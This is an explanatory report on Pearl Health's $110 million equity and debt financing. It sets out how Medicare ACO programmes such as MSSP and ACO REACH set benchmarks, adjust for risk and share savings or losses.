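# Pearl Health's $110 million financing and its AI platform for Medicare value-based care

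## Medicare payment and how Pearl Health began

Pearl Health is a New York company that helps doctors and hospitals take financial responsibility for the care of people on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. On 8 July Pearl Health (2026) announced $110 million of new capital, made up of $50 million in equity from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a $60 million credit facility from lenders led by Trinity Capital. The facility lets Pearl borrow up to that amount and repay it with interest. Pearl says it will spend the money on its AI software and on growth, including expansion into private Medicare plans.

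### How Medicare pays for care

Medicare covers more than 70 million people and costs over $1 trillion a year, according to government data cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Pearl Health banks $110M in fresh funding to build out tech*. Under the older fee-for-service model, Medicare pays for each visit, scan or operation, whatever the result. A doctor who keeps a patient with heart failure out of hospital earns nothing for preventing the admission. Value-based care is the general term for the alternative, in which payment depends partly on the quality and total cost of a patient's care.

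In *Investing in Pearl Health*, Agarwala (2021) made a doctor's case for paying primary care doctors a monthly sum per patient, with a share in the savings or losses on that patient's total costs. She is a physician and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so she was also explaining her firm's new investment. By her figures, primary care accounts for less than 5% of medical spending, but primary care doctors influence more than 80% of later costs. Under fee-for-service, those doctors have about 22 separately billable encounters a day. Monthly payments, she argued, would let them spend an hour at one patient's home and send another a text message.

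People receive Medicare in two main ways. In Traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a monthly sum per member to provide coverage, so the insurer gains when care costs less than expected. According to *A Data Book* (2026) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, 56% of the 63.9 million people with both hospital and medical coverage are in private plans, chiefly Medicare Advantage. Another 24% are in Traditional Medicare and belong to an accountable care organization or something similar, while 21% are in Traditional Medicare with neither.

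An accountable care organization (ACO) is a group of providers jointly responsible for the cost and quality of care for a defined set of Traditional Medicare patients. According to MedPAC's *Accountable Care Organization Payment Systems* (2024), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses past claims to identify people who got more of their primary care from the ACO's clinicians than from anyone else, and counts their costs towards that ACO. These patients do not enrol in the ACO and can still see any doctor who accepts Medicare. The ACO is responsible for the cost of that care too, including bills from unaffiliated hospitals.

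Doctors in an ACO generally still collect their ordinary fees, but after the end of the year CMS compares their patients' costs with a spending target, called the benchmark, which is based largely on what such patients cost in the past. If costs are below the benchmark and quality is good enough, the ACO receives part of the difference, known as shared savings. An ACO that has accepted "two-sided" risk also owes CMS money when costs exceed the benchmark. This gives doctors some of an insurer's incentives without involving an insurer, and MedPAC (2021) noted that ACOs avoid some of the overhead of Medicare Advantage plans, such as marketing, enrolment and paying claims.

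Two ACO programmes matter most for Pearl. The Medicare Shared Savings Program (MSSP) is permanent and the larger of the two, with 511 ACOs and 12.6 million patients according to CMS's *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights* (2026). ACO REACH is a test with higher financial stakes, and it has 74 ACOs and about 1.7 million patients. It ends on 31 December 2026, and a new model called LEAD will follow it.

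### Why a small practice might want a partner

MedPAC found that 77% of the primary care physicians who billed Traditional Medicare in 2023 took part in an MSSP ACO. But membership may not change a doctor's daily work much. When Pearl Health (2021) announced its first large investment, chief executive Michael Kopko complained that doctors in existing value-based arrangements, when asked how their practices differ from the fee-for-service days, say it is "pretty much the same". Pearl's founders wanted the individual doctor to feel the financial result, which is much harder for a small practice to take on.

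The first obstacle is size, because MSSP requires at least 5,000 assigned patients per ACO, as MedPAC notes. In 2022 Pearl's network had 25 practices with 75 physicians and about 4,000 Medicare patients, or about 160 patients per practice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Pearl Health clinches $75M backed by a16z to scale up value-based care*. By January 2023 the average had risen to roughly 360, but a practice of that size would still have needed thirteen others like it to reach the MSSP minimum.

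The figures Pearl Health (2026) gave for its size in February imply that each patient costs Medicare about $12,400 a year. At that average, 360 patients account for some $4.4 million of spending, most of it in places the practice does not control. A few long hospital stays could cause a 5% overrun, which is more than $220,000 before CMS and the ACO divide it. Pooling many practices evens out such bad luck but doesn't help a network whose patients generally cost too much. Kopko told Fierce Healthcare in 2023 that practices often lack the balance sheet to join these models on their own. He later told Chowdhry, in an interview in *Pearl Health*, that Pearl takes on some of the downside risk alongside its partners.

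A partner also supplies information and paperwork. CMS gives ACOs claims data on their patients, but somebody has to turn those records into a list of people to call this week, and somebody has to choose the contract. Kopko told Chowdhry that most providers do not know which level of risk suits their patients, and Pearl models the options with them.

Steadier income was another selling point, at least in ACO REACH. Kopko's slides, *Powering the Value-Based Future of Primary Care* (about 2024), described monthly payments that replace a practice's fees for primary care and leave its revenue from those services unchanged, with any shared savings on top. *What is ACO REACH?*, Pearl Health's brochure for doctors, contrasts this with MSSP, where practices are still paid mainly through fees. The pandemic had shown why steadier income mattered, since a practice that is paid by the visit loses income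 when patients stay home.

Aledade, agilon health and Privia Health sell services similar to Pearl's. In the 2023 Fierce Healthcare interview, Kopko said Pearl differed because it was purely a technology business. "We are not buying physicians," he said, and Pearl did not seek to employ them either. He added that Privia had historically required practices to adopt its own electronic records system.

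### The founders and the first practices

Kopko started his career at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and spent seven years at the health insurer Oscar Health, where he led sales, network development and business operations at different times. Steven Duque, Pearl's chief business officer, said in AlleyWatch's *Pearl Health Raises $50M to Help Providers Succeed in Value-Based Medicare Care* (2026) that Kopko had seen at Oscar how hard it is for an insurer to tie doctors' incentives to patients' health on its own.

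Duque names Kopko, Jeff De Flavio, Kevin Ryan and Ankit Patel as co-founders, but earlier accounts name only three. *Pearl Health Raises $18M to Support Independent Primary Care Physicians* (Pennic, 2021) lists Ryan as an investor alongside AlleyCorp, a New York firm that founds and funds companies. Kopko describes working out the idea with Ryan, De Flavio, Patel and the AlleyCorp team, so the roles of founder and backer overlapped. De Flavio, a doctor, had founded Groups: Recover Together, an addiction treatment company. Patel had worked at the CMS Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying for care, and at Clover Health, a Medicare Advantage insurer.

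According to Pearl Health, when Kopko met De Flavio and Patel in 2020, they were already planning a company around Direct Contracting, an Innovation Center test. It offered doctors monthly payments and a stake in the total cost of their patients' care. Pearl launched in November 2020. Direct Contracting's first performance year began on 1 April 2021 (CMS, *Notice of Accountable Care Organizations (ACOs) Participating in Performance Year 2026*, 2026). CMS later redesigned the test and ran it as ACO REACH from January 2023, so Pearl has depended on the same experimental programme since the company began.

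Pearl's software platform went live in 2022. Its first customers were independent primary care practices, and it grew quickly from a tiny base. By January 2023 it had 804 physicians in 120 practices, with about 43,000 Medicare patients in 29 states. At the time, Kopko predicted 1,500 to 2,500 physicians by early 2024. Pearl Health's *Year in Review* (2024) reported about 1,800 primary care providers (a term that can include nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in 43 states. Its staff had grown from around 60 to just over 100.

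### Walgreens

In September 2023 Pearl and the pharmacy chain Walgreens announced a partnership (Pearl Health, 2023). Pearl would bring its technology and its experience with risk contracts to community doctors. Walgreens would fill prescriptions, check that patients kept taking them, give immunisations, run diagnostic tests and help people home from hospital. The work was to start in 2024 with practices in ACO REACH and later expand to Medicare Advantage, according to the American Hospital Association's *Will Walgreens, Walmart Value-based Care Plays Pay Off?*.

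Walgreens' chief executive, Rosalind Brewer, had left earlier that month, and its care business had fallen short of investors' expectations, according to Axios' *Walgreens makes first health care move since CEO's exit* (2023). Fierce Healthcare's *Walgreens taps startup Pearl Health to accelerate push into value-based primary care* gives that unit's most recent quarterly loss as $113 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Walgreens had spent heavily to enter medicine through VillageMD, a chain of clinics. A deal with Pearl gave it a way to reach more doctors without buying their practices. Steve Wogen, a Walgreens executive, declined to disclose the terms and said the company did not intend to acquire Pearl.

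Neither company appears to have published results from the partnership or announced its end, so its outcome is unclear. Pearl featured it prominently in its review of 2023, but named only University of Vermont Health and MDX Hawaii as examples of its network in the July 2026 announcement. The most likely explanation is that Walgreens never became a large part of the business, though the companies' silence is weak evidence.

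### From small practices to hospital groups

Kopko said in January 2023 that Pearl was working its way up to larger groups and some big hospital systems. A 2023 CMS list of ACO REACH participants shows an early sign of this, as Pearl's name appears beside the ACO of Allina Health System in Minnesota. In July 2024 Pearl Health (2024) announced a partnership with MDX Hawaii, a physician network with more than 630 primary care physicians and long experience serving Medicare Advantage members. Two weeks later Pearl Health (2024) added PraxisCare and Adaugeo Healthcare Solutions in the Pacific Northwest, which already had their own ACOs. Kopko also counts BayCare, in Florida, among Pearl's main successes.

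The Vermont case shows why a hospital group might also want such a partner. University of Vermont Health Network had its own ACO, OneCare Vermont, which led a statewide payment reform under a special federal agreement. Valley News (2024) reported that, with that agreement due to expire, OneCare had decided to shut down at the end of 2025. For 2026, the network's flagship hospital, University of Vermont Medical Center, is in an MSSP ACO called Pearl Care 2. Pearl Health lists Porter Hospital, Elizabethtown Community Hospital and Community Health Centers of Burlington as the other participants. This is the ACO's first year, so CMS has not yet settled its accounts.

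Pearl's headline numbers mean something different when they include large networks. In January 2026, Accountable Health Partners and Pearl Health (2026) announced a collaboration in upstate New York. Accountable Health Partners has over 3,500 providers, but the agreement covers only about 12,000 Traditional Medicare patients. That is between three and four patients per provider, compared with more than 50 per physician for the 804 physicians Pearl had in 2023.

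### How large Pearl is

| Date | Clinicians | Medicare patients | States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75 physicians | 4,000 | 10 | Fierce Healthcare |
| January 2023 | 804 physicians | about 43,000 | 29 | Fierce Healthcare |
| End of 2023 | about 1,800 primary care providers | not given | 43 | Pearl Health |
| August 2024 | more than 2,000 primary care providers | not given | 43 | Pearl Health |
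| February 2026 | "thousands" of primary care providers | about 275,000 | 40+ | Pearl Health |
| July 2026 | more than 10,000 providers | over 250,000 | 40+ | Pearl Health |

The jump to 10,000 is partly a change of unit. The earlier figures are for physicians or primary care providers, while the latest is for "providers", which can include specialists. The number of patients is a better measure. Pearl had 275,000 in February, 64% more than a year earlier and equal to about 2% of the 14.3 million people CMS counts in ACOs and related models. The July figure of "over 250,000" may be the same number rounded down, or it may reflect a real decline, since patients die or move to Medicare Advantage during the year.

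Pearl's preferred measure is medical spend under management, the yearly cost of care for all the patients it is responsible for. In July, Pearl put it at about $3.6 billion, up from $2.4 billion one year earlier and $1.6 billion two years earlier. Weeks before, Kopko had given Chowdhry a slightly different series of $3.4 billion, $2.4 billion and about $1.1 billion. The difference in the earliest figure affects the growth rate, since spending a little more than doubled over two years on the July numbers but tripled on Kopko's.

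Medical spend is mostly money that Medicare pays to hospitals, specialists and other providers, not revenue for Pearl, whose income comes from a much smaller sum. Pearl gave no revenue figure with the July announcement. When Chowdhry asked about funding and revenue, Kopko gave the equity raised and the medical spend. Outside estimates are limited. Dealroom's *Pearl Health*, an entry in a start-up database, lists revenue of $9.0 million for 2022 and $30.5 million for 2023, and the sales-data firm LeadIQ gives an undated range of $50 million to $100 million. Even $100 million would be less than 3% of the $3.6 billion in medical spend.

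## The $110 million: $50 million of equity and $60 million of debt

Pearl raised $50 million of the $110 million by selling new shares, and it never has to repay that money. The other $60 million, about 55% of the total, is a credit facility, and Pearl must repay any amount it borrows from it.

### What each kind of capital costs

Pearl pays no interest on the equity, but the new investors receive part of the company, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage. At a $500 million valuation, for example, $50 million would buy a tenth of Pearl. Neither Pearl nor its investors announced a valuation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company the investors bought.

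Debt leaves ownership almost unchanged, but the company must pay lenders on fixed dates. Pearl's income depends on how often patients go to hospital, so a bad flu winter could wipe out its share of the savings while it still owed interest.

A secured loan also gives lenders a claim on the company's assets ahead of every shareholder. Venture investors usually come next because they tend to hold preferred stock, which lets them recover their money before founders and employees with common stock. Pearl has not published the terms of its shares.

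If Pearl drew the full $60 million, spent it, and then sold itself for $100 million, the lenders would take their $60 million plus any fees. That would leave less than $40 million for shareholders who had put in $125 million. With no debt, the shareholders would divide the whole $100 million. Borrowing increases shareholders' gains if Pearl does well, because they give up fewer shares, but it also increases their losses if Pearl does badly.

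### The terms of Trinity's loan

Pearl's announcement left out the interest rate and the repayment date. But Trinity Capital, a publicly traded lender, lists a secured loan to Pearl in its quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for June 2026. The loan is dated 17 June, three weeks before the announcement, and is due on 1 July 2031. Trinity's part was $18.5 million.

The interest rate is 5.3 percentage points above prime, the benchmark that US banks use for their best customers, with a minimum of 12%. Prime was 6.75% at the end of June, so Pearl was paying almost exactly the minimum. Pearl will therefore pay more if prime rises, but won't benefit if it falls.

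At 12%, interest on the $18.5 million is about $2.2 million a year. Pearl also owes a final payment of 2%, or $370,000, when the loan ends. If it drew all $60 million on the same terms, the interest would be about $7.2 million a year. That would be a heavy charge for a company of Pearl's probable size, at 7% to 14% of revenue on LeadIQ's rough estimate.

Pearl had drawn more than $18.5 million in total, but the exact amount is unclear. Two investment vehicles linked to Trinity hold further portions of the same loan, and Trinity's list does not give their size. Trinity marks investments to which it has committed money it has not yet paid out, and Pearl's loan has no such mark. This may be because Pearl can draw the rest of the $60 million only after meeting agreed targets, as is common in loans to young companies. Or other lenders may be due to provide the rest, since Trinity only "led" the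 facility. Either way, Pearl does not appear to have received the full $60 million.

Trinity also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy 1,029,339 common shares at $0.22 each until June 2036. Trinity valued the warrant at $205,000, or about 20 cents a share. A right to buy a share cannot be worth more than the share itself, so Trinity must think a common share is worth at least 20 cents. This is not enough to calculate Pearl's total value, because the number of shares is not public and investors normally pay more for preferred stock than for common.

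The warrant is small, at about 1% of the loan's value. It gives Trinity a small share of the gain if Pearl does very well, but most of Trinity's return will come from interest.

Pearl's rate was the highest among the six US borrowers that Trinity classes as healthcare technology companies. PurpleLab, which analyses medical claims, was paying 11.5%, and Paytient, which helps people spread out their medical bills, was paying 10.8%. B.Well Connected Health, which brings patients' records together, was paying 11.8%, but its final payment of 3% makes the overall cost of its loan much the same as Pearl's. Trinity was therefore charging Pearl roughly what it charges other young technology companies, though at the high end, even though Pearl says it became profitable in 2025.

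Trinity's other loans help explain these prices, because a lender that loses all its money on some loans has to charge more on others. Trinity had lent $11.9 million to Nomad Health, a healthcare staffing company, and by June it valued those loans at zero. Trinity Capital (2026) nevertheless reported investment income of $87.2 million for the quarter, 25.5% more than a year earlier.

### The equity investors and the earlier rounds

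Viking Global Investors, AlleyCorp and Ulysses Capital joined Andreessen Horowitz in the equity round. Press reports differ on whether it was a Series B or a Series C, letters that mark the order of a venture-backed company's main share sales. Pennic (2026), in *Pearl Health Secures $110M to Scale AI-Driven Value-Based Care Platform for Medicare*, called it a Series B. Axios called it a Series C, as did Pearl's chief business officer, Steven Duque, in an interview with AlleyWatch.

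Series C is the correct label. Cooley, the law firm, advised Pearl on both deals, and its *Pearl Health Raises $110 Million* (2026) refers to the January 2023 financing as the Series B.

Pearl Health (2023) announced that earlier financing as a $75 million round, which also combined equity ($55 million) with borrowing (an "anticipated" $20 million line of credit). Andreessen Horowitz's growth fund and Viking co-led the round. It is not public whether Pearl ever drew on the credit line or whether Trinity's loan replaces it.

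Between the two rounds, the total rose from $75 million to $110 million, but the equity fell from $55 million to $50 million. All of the increase came from borrowing capacity, which tripled. Over the same period, Pearl's patient numbers grew about sixfold. Pearl may have needed less from shareholders because it had started to make money, or investors in 2026 may have wanted too much of the company in return for a larger sum. Without a valuation for either round, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

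Most of the money came from investors who already knew the company. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in 2021 and 2023, and AlleyCorp helped start Pearl. Of the four investors named in 2026, only Ulysses Capital was not among those Pearl named in 2023. Existing investors have seen the accounts, so their decision to invest more is some evidence that the business is healthy. But they also have an interest in supporting the value of their stakes. A new lead investor would have given a more independent judgment of the price.

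Fierce Healthcare's *Pearl Health banks $110M in fresh funding* and Axios both report that Pearl has raised $125 million in equity in total. Its rounds of $18 million in 2021, $55 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2026 add up to $123 million. Rounding or a small initial investment could explain the other $2 million.

The total given in 2023 is harder to reconcile. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Andreessen Horowitz on that deal, put Pearl's funding by then at more than $100 million, but $18 million and $75 million add up to only $93 million. If the $125 million equity figure is correct, at least $5 million of the gap was probably not equity and may have been other borrowing.

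### What Pearl plans to do with the money

Pearl Health's announcement listed its AI platform first among the uses for the money. Duque told AlleyWatch that the money would go into two parts of the platform: Performance Intelligence, which answers staff members' questions about their patients' costs and care, and Care Orchestration, a set of AI agents for scheduling and follow-up. Pearl also wants to use the money to pursue more contracts with hospital systems and insurers, a place in Medicare Advantage, and what it calls "new risk offerings", a term it did not explain.

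Pearl gave no budget for any of these, and did not say which would be funded with equity and which with the loan. Companies usually prefer to fund software development and entry into a new market with equity, because both take years to pay off and may fail. A loan at 12% suits spending that brings in cash fairly soon, or covering the gap between doing the work and getting paid.

Vineeta Agarwala of Andreessen Horowitz praised Pearl for helping providers through technology "rather than clinical workforce expansion". This is the main financial argument for the company, because software can serve more patients at little extra cost, while a business that hires nurses for every new group of patients needs more money each time it grows. If Pearl works as she describes, the $50 million of equity should fund a lot of growth. But even with software, taking on financial risk for more patients requires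 capital.

### Why a company that takes on medical risk borrows

An ACO does most of its work long before it gets paid. If a Pearl practice keeps a patient out of hospital in January 2026, the saving counts towards the 2026 performance year, which runs until December. CMS then waits for late bills, calculates each ACO's costs and quality, and announces the results. It published the 2024 MSSP results in late August 2025. On that timetable, the ACO would be paid for the January saving around September 2027, about 20 months after the care.

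Pearl has to pay its engineers and other staff throughout. The gap also widens as the company grows, because it pays to serve this year's patients right away, while its income reflects the smaller number of patients it had last year. A company can therefore be profitable on paper and still run short of cash. Borrowing against future income is a normal way to deal with this.

CMS also requires proof that an ACO can cover its losses. Under the MSSP regulations (42 CFR 425.204), an ACO that has accepted two-sided risk must set up a "repayment mechanism", which can be money in escrow, a surety bond, or a letter of credit on which Medicare can draw. The amount is 0.5% of the yearly Medicare hospital and medical costs of the ACO's patients or 1% of what its participating providers earn from Traditional Medicare, whichever is smaller. ACO REACH also requires a financial guarantee but uses a different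 formula.

For an ACO with the minimum 5,000 patients, at about $12,400 each, total costs would be $62 million and the MSSP guarantee at most $310,000. If the same formula applied to all $3.6 billion of Pearl's medical spend, the guarantee would be at most $18 million. Pearl's actual guarantees will differ, because many of its patients are in ACO REACH and its partners may provide part of the security. Still, guarantees could tie up a significant amount of money for a company that has raised $125 million in equity in total.

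The guarantee covers only a fraction of what an ACO might lose. If costs for those 5,000 patients ran 5% over the benchmark, the overrun would be $3.1 million, ten times the guarantee. A 1.4% overrun across all of Pearl's patients would equal the $50 million of new equity, before CMS and Pearl's partners took their shares of the loss. Such a result is unlikely in a large and varied group of patients, and gains in one ACO can offset losses in another, but Pearl still needs reserves that an ordinary software company does not.

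Pearl has not said that it will use Trinity's money for guarantees or to cover late settlements. The limited public information suggests a general loan to a growing company. Trinity's spokesman on the deal, Phil Gager, works in its technology lending business, and Trinity has a separate business that lends against specific assets, such as money a borrower is owed. But even if Pearl spends the loan on software, that frees other money to hold in escrow or pay salaries until CMS settles.

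### How the mix compares with similar companies

Pearl was one of several companies in value-based care to raise large sums within a year. Fierce Healthcare gives these figures for three others:

| Company | Date | Equity | Debt | Debt as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strive Health | September 2025 | $300 million | $250 million | 45% |
| Aledade | December 2025 | none | $500 million | 100% |
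| Honest Health | February 2026 | $140 million in all, split not given | split not given | unknown |
| Pearl Health | July 2026 | $50 million | $60 million | 55% |

Debt is a normal part of financing this business. Aledade, Pearl's larger rival in primary care, took a debt facility more than eight times the size of Pearl's and sold no shares with it. A bigger company with more years of settlements can show lenders a steadier record. Aledade may not have drawn the full amount of its facility.

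Strive Health's financing is the closest match in its mix of equity and debt, though it was five times as large. Strive specialises in kidney disease, where each patient costs far more than the average Medicare patient and preventing an emergency saves more. Fierce Healthcare describes this as part of a shift by investors from general primary care towards companies that manage a single specialty. Chamber Cardio, which works with heart specialists, raised $60 million earlier in 2026. Pearl's equity round was thus modest for its field, and investors had begun to favour its kind of company less.

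### The argument over investor-backed intermediaries

The capital has to earn a return, which comes out of Medicare contracts, and critics of companies like Pearl object to this. Physicians for a National Health Program, a doctors' group that advocates a single public insurer, led a campaign against Direct Contracting, the programme in which Pearl began. The group argued that the government was letting profit-seeking companies into Traditional Medicare, where they would keep money meant for care, and that patients became part of the experiment without choosing to. Some Democrats in Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, also called for the programme to end.

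CMS responded in 2022 by redesigning the program as ACO REACH. It raised the minimum share of votes that participating providers must hold on an ACO's governing board from 25% to 75%. This gave doctors and hospitals more control over the ACO, but investors could still own the company that runs it and take a share of the savings.

The size of that share is central to the dispute, and Pearl has not published its own. The cost of its capital gives a partial idea of it. Interest on a fully drawn $60 million would come to about $29 a year for each of Pearl's 250,000 patients. If shareholders expected to earn 20% a year on their $125 million, which is an assumption and not a disclosed target, that would add $100 per patient. They would probably collect this return by selling their shares at a higher price, which would depend on what Pearl can earn from its contracts. Together, the two sums are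 a little under 1% of the $3.6 billion of medical spend. An ACO may save only a few per cent of its spend, so these sums could be a large part of the savings.

Who bears this cost depends on whether the savings are real. If a practice's patients cost less because of Pearl's help, Medicare keeps its part of the difference, and Pearl's cut comes out of what would otherwise go to the doctors, who can decide whether the service is worth it. If the benchmark was too generous, Medicare pays for savings that never happened, and taxpayers fund the investors' return. The critics' case is much stronger in the second situation.

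The companies reply that small practices cannot do this on their own. That is convincing for an independent practice with a few hundred Medicare patients. It faces the danger of a bad year, and a bank is unlikely to lend it money against savings that CMS might confirm in 20 months. Someone has to put up the guarantee and will want to be paid for it.

Doctors can also form an ACO together, or join one that a hospital runs, instead of relying on a venture-backed company. Many new ACOs can start in MSSP without owing anything for losses. Since 2024, CMS has also offered some small new ACOs $250,000 at the start and quarterly payments for two years, which it recovers from their later savings. This gives them capital without investors, but no software or experienced staff.

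The reply is also weaker for the customers Pearl now pursues. A hospital system has its own capital and needs Pearl's less. It has to believe that Pearl's software and advice will lower its patients' costs by more than Pearl charges.

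## How Medicare's spending targets become income or losses for Pearl

In 2026 Pearl has two ACOs in ACO REACH. Pearl Network uses the Global option, in which CMS lowers the benchmark by a fixed discount and the ACO then takes 100% of the savings or losses. Pearl Primary Care Network uses the Professional option, which has no discount, but the ACO takes at most half of the savings or losses.

CMS's *ACO REACH Model List of PY 2026 Participants* (2026) lists 65 of the 74 ACOs under the Global option. Pearl's Professional ACO, however, covers 32 states and the District of Columbia, compared with 16 states and the District for its Global ACO.

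Both of Pearl's ACOs joined in 2023, so CMS's *ACO REACH Model Third Amended and Restated Participation Agreement* (2025) contains the terms for both. CMS changed several terms for 2026, the programme's last year, and most of the changes make it harder for an ACO to earn money. The figures below are for 2026 unless another year is given.

### Which patients count

Before the year begins, CMS aligns patients with each ACO, mostly based on past claims. Patients can also choose by naming their main doctor on Medicare's website or signing a form, and their choice overrides the claims. Every quarter, an ACO can add patients who have chosen one of its doctors, according to the *ACO Comparison Chart* (2026) from NAACOS, a trade association for ACOs.

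An ACO may therefore recruit patients, within limits. CMS writes the form patients use to name their doctor, and the ACO may not send it outside its service area. A patient who changes their mind can ask for a new form and name a different doctor. Pearl Health's *Group Network Rules* require practices to help with recruitment.

### How CMS sets the benchmark

For patients it aligned through claims, CMS builds the benchmark in five steps:

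1. It finds out what the ACO's current doctors' patients cost Medicare in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and adjusts for how sick those patients were.
2. It raises those costs to 2026 levels using the national growth in Medicare spending per person and changes in local prices. It then averages the three years, giving 60% of the weight to 2019, 30% to 2018 and 10% to 2017.
3. It calculates what an average patient in the same counties would cost.
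4. It blends the two figures, with 60% of the weight on the ACO's own past and 40% on the region.
5. It adjusts the result for where the ACO's present patients live and how sick they are, and multiplies it by the number of months they spend with the ACO.

Suppose an ACO's own past costs come to $1,180 per patient per month in 2026 money, and the regional figure is $1,230. The blend is $1,200. With 10,000 patients of average health who all stay for the year, the benchmark is $144 million. (Pearl's own patients cost a little less, at about $1,030 a month.)

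In 2024 and 2025 the regional figure had a 45% weight, which would have made this ACO's blend $1,202.50. The change therefore costs the ACO $2.50 per patient per month, or $300,000 a year. An ACO with higher costs than its region would gain from the same change, because its benchmark moves closer to its own high spending. Pearl Health's *ACO REACH 2026* (2025) pointed out that this could help organisations that used to spend heavily and have recently brought their costs under control. CMS also limits how far the regional figure can move the benchmark. The blend cannot exceed the ACO's own past costs by more than 3% of the national average cost, or fall below them by more than 2% of that average.

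The base years are now quite old. If a practice reduced its patients' costs in 2021, before it joined Pearl, its benchmark would still reflect what they cost in 2019. The practice would start with a saving that Pearl did not produce. A practice whose costs had grown faster than the national average since 2019 would start with a loss.

CMS puts patients who chose their doctor in a separate group and uses 2021 to 2023 as their base years. If an ACO had fewer than 500 of these patients in each of those years, CMS uses only the regional figure for them.

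### How patients' health changes the benchmark

Patients with several serious illnesses cost more than healthy ones, and without an adjustment an ACO would make the most money by avoiding them. CMS therefore gives each patient a risk score based on details such as age and the diagnoses on the previous year's claims. If the average score of an ACO's patients is 5% above the national average, its benchmark is 5% higher.

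This gives ACOs a reason to record more diagnoses. In the example, a 1% rise in the average score adds $1.44 million to the benchmark, whether patients have become sicker or their doctors have only recorded more of their conditions. CMS says it wants to steer providers' resources away from this kind of coding, and it limits the gains in several ways.

Each ACO's average risk score can rise or fall by no more than 3% from its 2022 level, with an allowance for changes in patients' age and similar characteristics. If scores across the whole programme have grown since 2019, CMS also reduces every standard ACO's score by up to 1%.

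According to CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update*, some ACOs' scores grew a lot between 2019 and 2022, before the existing cap took effect. For 2026, CMS therefore also limits a standard ACO's final score to no more than 3% above its 2019 level. There is no matching limit on how far the score can fall.

This could matter a great deal to an ACO whose scores rose early. Suppose its average score was 1.00 in 2019, 1.05 in 2022 and 1.07 in 2026. The growth since 2022 is within the 3% cap, so under the old rules CMS would have applied only the programme-wide reduction, leaving a score of about 1.06. The new limit lowers the score to 1.03. If a score of 1.00 gives a benchmark of $144 million, the new limit reduces the ACO's benchmark by about $4.2 million.

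CMS has also finished moving to V28, a newer version of its risk model that it uses for Medicare Advantage too. V28's weight was 67% in 2025 and is now 100%. It counts fewer diagnoses than the version it replaced. Because CMS measures each ACO against the national average, the change mainly hurts ACOs whose scores relied more than most on the diagnoses that no longer count.

Pearl Health predicted in *ACO REACH 2026 Program Updates*, a guide for its practices, that the new limit would have little effect on practices with typical coding. It also said it had been reviewing patients' charts for accuracy and would introduce tools to help doctors document conditions. This work has a legitimate purpose, since a practice that leaves out real illnesses gets a benchmark that is too low. But it can raise Pearl's income without changing patients' care. The work is also worth less than before, because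 an ACO that has reached the limit gains nothing from a higher score.

### Monthly payments and the year's bills

CMS pays each of Pearl's ACOs the monthly sums that replace doctors' fees for primary care, and Pearl passes the money on to its practices. NAACOS puts these payments at roughly 2% to 7% of the total cost of care. For the example ACO, that is between $2.9 million and $10.1 million a year, or $24 to $84 per patient per month.

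CMS does not later adjust the basic payment for the number of visits, so a practice that sees its patients more often gets nothing extra. CMS counts the payment toward the patients' costs for the year.

Other monthly payments change only when the money arrives, which helps with cash flow but is not a source of profit. An ACO can receive an additional sum for primary care, but CMS takes back the full amount at settlement. Both of Pearl's ACOs also use the Advanced Payment Option, under which CMS pays some of the expected fees for other services in advance and later adjusts the amount to match actual claims.

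CMS adds up everything it spends on the patients' hospital and medical care, inside and outside Pearl's network, but excludes suspicious surges in billing. For 2024, it removed spending on certain urinary catheter supplies and ostomy bags, so ACOs were not held responsible for suspect claims from suppliers they may never have dealt with.

An ACO can also protect itself against a few extremely expensive patients by joining a stop-loss arrangement. CMS sets a threshold for how far a patient's costs can exceed the predicted amount. It removes 80% of the costs above that threshold from the ACO's total, and all costs above twice the threshold. The ACO pays a charge for this protection, and CMS adjusts the payouts to equal the charges across all participating ACOs, so in effect they insure one another. CMS's public list of participants does not show which ACOs have joined the arrangement.

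### What an ACO keeps or owes

At the end of the year, CMS compares the patients' costs with a final benchmark:

*Final benchmark = original benchmark − quality withhold + amount earned back − Global discount ± population adjustment*

The population adjustment reflects how disadvantaged the patients are. CMS adds $10, $20 or $30 a month for each patient in the three most disadvantaged tenths and deducts $10 a month for each patient in the three least disadvantaged tenths. The example leaves out this adjustment and, for now, assumes that the ACO earns back its full quality withhold.

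If the 10,000 patients cost 5% less than the original benchmark of $144 million, the gross saving is $7.2 million. Under Global, CMS first takes a discount of 4% of the benchmark, or $5.76 million, and the ACO keeps the remaining $1.44 million. Under Professional, the ACO gets half of the $7.2 million, or $3.6 million.

A Global ACO earns more than a Professional ACO only when gross savings exceed about 7.3% of the benchmark. A Professional ACO keeps 50% of savings up to 5% of its benchmark and 35% of the next 5%, while a Global ACO keeps every extra dollar between 5% and 10%. At 10% savings, the Global ACO earns $8.64 million and the Professional ACO earns $6.12 million.

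Losses are much larger under Global. If costs are 1% over the original benchmark, the overrun is $1.44 million. The Professional ACO owes $720,000, while the Global ACO owes $7.2 million because the discount lowers its target by $5.76 million. A Global ACO can save Medicare money and still owe CMS. If its patients cost 2% less than the original benchmark, it has a gross saving of $2.88 million but owes CMS the same amount.

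The discount has risen over time. It was 3% in 2023 and 2024, 3.5% in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The same 5% gross saving would therefore have left the Global ACO with $2.88 million in 2024 and $2.16 million in 2025, so its reward has halved in two years. (NAACOS lists the 2026 discount as 3.5%, but the contract gives 4%.)

The discount is CMS's main way to ensure that Medicare gains from the Global option. It accounted for 95% of the agency's net savings against benchmarks in 2024, according to CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Performance Results Highlights* (2026).

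The higher discount may also have changed which option is better for a typical ACO. With gross savings of 6.7%, the programme average in 2024, the example ACO would have earned about $5.3 million under Global that year and $4.5 million under Professional. On 2026 terms, the same savings rate would earn it about $3.9 million under Global and still $4.5 million under Professional. Pearl has an ACO in each option, so it could place the practices it expects to save most in Pearl Network and the others in Pearl Primary Care Network, but it has not said how it assigns them.

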